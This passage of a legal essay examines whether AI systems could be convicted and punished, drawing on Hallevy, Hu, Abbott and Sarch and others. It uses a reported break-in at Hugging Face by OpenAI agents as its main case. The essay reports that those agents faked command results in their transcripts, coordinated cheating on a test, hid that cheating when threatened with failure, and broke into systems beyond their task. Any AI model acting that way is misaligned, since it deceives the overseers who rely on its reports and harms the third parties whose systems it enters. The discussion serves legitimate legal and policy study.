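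A defence lawyer would challenge the transcripts as evidence. A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its actions, and these agents had experimented with falsifying their own records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately faked command results. But all the fakes the investigators saw were easily noticed tests, and they found no successful alteration of the source records for July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI defined as in scope. The agents also went on to do what their reasoning described, which is good evidence that the reasoning was connected to their conduct.

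So if functional evidence can ever establish intent in a machine, it probably does here. Anyone who still denies that the agents had intent must be asking for something more, such as consciousness or an understanding of wrongdoing, and has to show that the offence requires it.

Identifying the defendant would be harder under Hallevy's theory. One agent set up the message board, another directed much of the research into cheating, and a third found a way to begin the attack, which hundreds joined within hours. A court could call some of them perpetrators and others accomplices. But they were separate runs of a few models, and one internal OpenAI model accounted for nearly all of the activity. Treating each run as an offender would produce about 700 defendants, each of which existed only while its task lasted. A court could instead treat the model as the offender, but then the agent that refused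 to take part was probably the same defendant as the ones that broke in.

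## Deciding whether to convict and punish an AI system

A court that finds an AI system met every element of an offence still has to decide whether a conviction would achieve anything. As a test case, Abbott and Sarch imagine a program called Random Shopper that buys necessities for college dorms. Its developers start it on Amazon. It learns from users that other websites are cheaper and that people understand "necessities" broadly, and then it buys Ecstasy, a purchase its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. If no identifiable person was criminally culpable, this is a Hard AI Crime, and the program is the only possible defendant.

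### The aims of punishment and the available sentences

Lawyers usually give four aims for punishment. Retribution gives offenders what they deserve. Deterrence discourages offending by making people fear the penalty. Rehabilitation changes offenders so that they behave better, and incapacitation prevents them from offending again.

According to Giannini, Hallevy's 2015 book concludes that retribution and deterrence would be useless against a machine, though both still matter for any people who took part in the offence. Rehabilitation can work on a machine, because further learning can lead it to better decisions. Incapacitation is the last resort, for systems that have proved unable to change through learning.

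This is hard to reconcile with something Hallevy wrote two years earlier. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Roombas in the Big House?*, he argues that leaving any group outside the criminal law damages everyone else's confidence, because that group would "have no incentive to obey the law". But if punishment cannot deter a machine, subjecting it to criminal law gives it no incentive either.

The two aims Hallevy keeps also don't require a conviction. An owner can retrain a faulty system or switch it off, and a regulator can order a recall. When Swiss police seized the real Random Darknet Shopper, they stopped the program for a while without a court having to decide whether it had a guilty mind. They later returned it to its creators with everything it had bought except the Ecstasy.

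Hallevy has nevertheless worked out what sentences would look like. In an interview reposted as Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective*, he begins with what a punishment takes away from a person and looks for the equivalent. Prison takes away freedom. A corporation's freedom is its legal ability to do business, so six years' imprisonment would mean a six-year ban on business. He applies the same method to robots:

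- Death: the authorities shut the robot down for good.
- Imprisonment: they bar it from its useful daily tasks for the length of the sentence.
- Probation: the robot keeps working while technicians supervise and correct it.
- Community service: a household robot spends some months helping in the public library or cleaning the streets.
- Fine: a system with money of its own pays like anyone else, and one without money pays in work.

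Hallevy doubts that imprisonment would work as well on robots as on people, and he prefers community service. Under either punishment, most of the loss falls on the owner, who has to manage without the robot. The robot loses something only if it has interests of its own, and no element of an offence requires it to have any.

These sentences are harder to apply to software. Each of the agents that broke into Hugging Face existed only while it did its task, so none were left to imprison by the time anyone investigated. A court could shut down the underlying model instead, but that would also stop every harmless copy of it.

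### The comparison with corporations

Hallevy's comparison of AI systems to corporations extends beyond sentencing. *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) quotes a passage from *When Robots Kill* in which he writes that criminal law long ago recognised that a corporation "possesses life, freedom, body, and property". He thinks it would be unreasonable to decide differently for AI systems, because they physically simulate those attributes much better than an abstract entity like a corporation does.

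The comparison with corporations refutes the objection that only human beings can be criminal defendants, but it is less helpful on the guilty mind. American federal courts convict corporations under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*, which makes a corporation liable for what its agents do on its behalf, for its benefit and within their authority (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016, *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*). If a sales manager bribes an official to win a contract, the court treats the manager's intent as the company's, so it doesn't need a theory of how a company could have a mind of its own.

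Random Shopper has no manager within it as a company does. Its developers and owner are separate from it, and in a Hard AI Crime none of them had a guilty mind that a court could attribute to the program. Bhargava and Velasquez make a similar point about moral responsibility. Corporations consist of agents and act through them, while AI systems do neither, so they think it may be easier to argue directly that an AI system is responsible than to argue by analogy with corporations. They accept that the law already holds some non-human entities liable. Their argument therefore does not refute Hallevy's case about the elements of an offence, but it removes the support he wanted from company law.

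Ying Hu gives the best reply in *Robot Criminals* (2019), which defends criminal liability for some robots. Giannini explains that Hu borrows from the philosopher Peter French, who argued that a corporation acts intentionally when it acts for corporate reasons, under policies set by its internal decision structure. Hu thinks a robot's moral algorithms can play the same role. She adds that American courts sometimes hold a corporation liable without holding any of its human agents liable.

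Gless and colleagues describe a Swiss rule of this kind, under which a company can be fined up to five million francs if its poor organisation makes it impossible to trace an offence in its business to a particular person. But the fault there lies in how people ran the company, and they could have run it better. Random Shopper did not choose its own training or decide how closely anyone would supervise it.

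Weigend argues in *Forms of Robot Liability* that a corporation's managers can respond to a conviction by compensating the victims and changing how the company operates, but a robot can do neither, although retraining might improve its performance. Weigend thinks corporate criminal liability is based more on "crime-preventive pragmatism" than on consistent theory. If that is right, supporters of robot liability can't rely on the corporate precedent alone and have to show that convicting robots would be useful too.

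He would rather extend corporate liability to cover harm done by robots that a corporation controls and that operate for its benefit. This would give the court a defendant with money and managers. It would not work everywhere. Germany, for example, still has no true criminal liability for companies, and a draft law with some features of such liability failed in 2021.

### Whether a machine can deserve blame

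Gless and colleagues chose German law as their main test because it is demanding, reasoning that if robot liability could fit there, it could fit anywhere. German courts treat blameworthiness as a constitutional requirement, and the Constitutional Court has held that even a constitutional amendment could not abolish this requirement, because it is rooted in human dignity. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice explained that the law may blame adults because they can choose right over wrong.

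Gless and colleagues argued in 2016 that robots could not do this. In their view, robots did not set their own goals or reflect on whether their actions were good or bad. Robots also had no understanding of themselves as beings with a past and a future, so they could not connect a punishment with their earlier actions.

Some German scholars avoid the question of free will by treating conviction as a way to restore public trust in a rule. A burglar's conduct implies that the rule against burglary can be ignored, and the conviction contradicts this. A toddler who takes a toy from a shop does not challenge the rule against theft in this way. Gless and colleagues compare robots to the toddler, because a robot cannot take part in an argument about what the rules should be.

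Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder reach the opposite conclusion from much the same theory. Weigend considers theirs probably the most sophisticated argument for robot liability. According to Weigend, they hold that freedom is something society attributes to people. If people come to expect robots to follow norms, as they now expect companies to, then a robot that breaks a norm could weaken it and make a response from criminal law necessary. Weigend finds this unlikely today but concedes that nobody can disprove it.

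Progress in AI has weakened part of the 2016 argument by Gless and colleagues. Current models can discuss right and wrong at length, and the agent that stayed out of the Hugging Face attack judged the other agents' actions malicious. People can dispute whether this is moral understanding, but these systems can at least evaluate an action as bad. Gless and colleagues thought that ability might one day make robots open to blame.

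The point about past and future has held up better. If engineers retrain a model months after an offence, the model may not remember it. They could show the model the transcript, but reading about a crime is different from remembering committing it.

A machine that deserves blame might still be a poor candidate for punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers a future military robot that commits a war crime and argues that it could deserve blame even though it cannot feel pain. Whether to punish it then depends on why we punish people. Punishing the robot would fail if the purpose is to make offenders suffer, but a guilty verdict may be enough if the purpose is to condemn the act publicly.

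### Whether punishment can deter a machine

Peter Asaro's *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn* (2011) adapts its title from Lord Thurlow's remark that a corporation has neither a soul to damn nor a body to kick. Asaro sees important similarities between robots and corporations, but doubts that punishing a robot would deter anything. In his view, deterrence works only on agents who recognise that their own choices resemble those of others who were punished. A burglar who hears that a friend has gone to prison realises that he could be next, but Random Shopper does not connect the punishment of others with its own choices.

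Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, suggest that punishing one artificial agent could educate others if they were intelligent enough, just as corporations pay attention when a court punishes one of them. In a 2015 Fortune excerpt from *Humans Need Not Apply*, Jerry Kaplan argues that punishment works by interfering with an offender's goals, and that intelligent machines have goals, as people and corporations do.

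Kaplan's argument works for a machine that counts penalties against an action when deciding what to do. But someone has to program a simple machine to do this, and could just as easily program it to follow the rule. The argument is stronger for systems that learn their behaviour, because developers can't reliably make them follow a rule.

The Hugging Face agents provide some evidence on both sides. The threat of a failing score affected many of them, but they responded by hiding their cheating rather than stopping. People do this too, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control capable systems by threatening them. The threat was also about failing a test, which gives no reason to think that the agents would have cared about a criminal conviction.

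### Hu's case for punishing some robots

Hu complains that Hallevy never describes in enough detail which robots he means or explains why society should use criminal law against them. She writes that he seems to assume that extending liability from corporations to robots "requires little justification". Her complaint is fair, because Hallevy has given up retribution and deterrence and needs some other reason to hold a trial.

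Hu limits her own proposal to "smart robots", which must meet three conditions:

1. The robot has algorithms that can make nontrivial morally relevant decisions, meaning choices between actions that ordinary people might consider right or wrong.
2. It can communicate those decisions to humans. Giannini takes this to include the alternatives it considered and the weight it gave to each.
3. It has permission to act on its environment without immediate human supervision.

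Hu's conditions give a court more guidance than Hallevy's five attributes of intelligence. They would also excuse Random Shopper, unless it can make moral choices and report them. Hu's theory therefore covers only some Hard AI Crimes.

She gives three reasons for convicting the robots that qualify. Conviction expresses the community's disapproval, which matters most when no human is at fault, and it can give victims emotional relief. She also expects conviction to help investigators find guilty people, because those who did nothing wrong would have less to fear from cooperating. This last reason is doubtful, since a guilty manager would also gladly help convict the robot.

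Hu proposes a separate criminal code for robots, which would also make manufacturers and trainers liable if they failed to prevent violations. The penalties she proposes include destroying the robot, rewriting its moral algorithms (which she compares to a hospital order), keeping it out of use, and fines paid from an insurance fund. The fund would make it possible to fine a robot that has no money, but people would have to pay into it.

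Christina Mulligan's *Revenge Against Robots* (2018) gives victims' feelings a much larger role. Giannini explains that Mulligan thinks victims' satisfaction can justify punishing a robot, whether or not it is morally culpable. She would revive noxal surrender, an old practice in which the owner hands over the thing that did the damage. The victim or the victim's family could then do what they liked with the robot.

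There is some evidence that people want to punish AI systems. In *The Conflict between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues ran two studies with 3,559 participants on public attitudes to legal personhood for AI and existing ways to assign liability. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states. But they did not believe the punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence, and they were unwilling to let the agents own assets or have physical independence, which fines and imprisonment would seem to require.

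That study predates ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed. Lima and colleagues ran a later set of studies, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), and found that how much people blamed an AI system depended mainly on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all. The harm or unfairness of the outcome affected their blame for designers and users much more than their blame for the AI. Neither paper tested Mulligan's central claim, that real victims would feel better after seeing a robot punished.

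### Abbott and Sarch's answer

Abbott and Sarch reject punishing AI, but they take the case for it more seriously than most critics do. They expect punishment to deter people more than machines. If a court could deactivate or reprogram Random Shopper, developers and owners of similar programs would have a reason to be more careful. A conviction could also express condemnation. They argue that the law's requirement of culpability need not prevent a conviction, because legal culpability can differ from moral blameworthiness.

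Against these benefits they set four costs:

- Conceptual confusion: convicting machines could muddle basic ideas such as guilt.
- Expressive costs: a conviction could send the wrong message, for instance that the machine is a moral equal of its victim.
- Spillover: the penalty harms innocent people who own or depend on the system.
- Rights creep: a system with criminal duties may start to acquire legal rights.

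Spillover is hard to separate from the deterrent benefit, since deactivating Random Shopper makes owners careful only because they lose something when it happens. Hallevy seems untroubled by rights creep. He told Reason that corporations accept criminal liability as part of a "deal" that gives them basic rights, including the right to sue their own shareholders, and that he sees no significant difference for AI.

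Abbott and Sarch conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for people and, where needed, wider civil liability would bring much the same benefits as punishing AI systems, with fewer drawbacks. If Random Shopper's owner had to pay for any harm the program did, they would have the same reason to take care, and no court would have to decide what the program knew.

However, civil liability doesn't condemn anyone, and in a Hard AI Crime it is unclear whether there is anyone to condemn. Writing about corporations, Bhargava and Velasquez reject the idea that every bad outcome creates an amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. Abbott and Sarch reply that harm from a sophisticated AI system may be more than an accident. Bhargava and Velasquez seem to be right about Random Shopper. The Hugging Face attack is much harder to call an accident, but its size is also a reason to look closely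 at the company that ran the agents.

### Legal personhood and current law

Hallevy's claim concerns existing law, so it matters whom criminal statutes cover. Many US federal offences begin with the word "whoever". Under the Dictionary Act, which defines common terms in federal statutes, "whoever" and "person" include corporations and several other kinds of organisation "as well as individuals". AI systems are not on the list. The word "include" leaves some room for additions, but courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, so an AI system could not be an inventor.

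The most direct objection to Hallevy may be that a machine could meet both elements of an offence and still fall outside the wording of the statute. A legislature could extend the statute to AI systems without giving them all the legal powers that people have. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) distinguishes between having legal duties, which matters for responsibility, and having legal powers such as making contracts, which matters for commerce. An AI system could in principle have duties under criminal law without being able to own a house.

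Several American states have instead moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho barred personhood for AI in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. Human-like chatbots have increased interest in the subject, and a policy brief from the Institute for Family Studies (2026) mentions companies such as Character.AI that advertise their chatbots as human-like. Laws like these are compatible with Hallevy's 2015 position because they change the definitions.

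European institutions have considered personhood without adopting it. The European Parliament raised the possibility of "electronic persons" in 2017, but Weigend notes that the European Commission did not take it up in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which relied on regulating products and holding manufacturers and users responsible. In Britain, the Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law* described legal personality for some AI systems as a potentially radical option but did not recommend it. Criminal lawyers are still debating AI in criminal justice, which was the subject of the International Association of Penal Law's 2024 congress.

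The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation does not depend on what any of the agents knew or intended.
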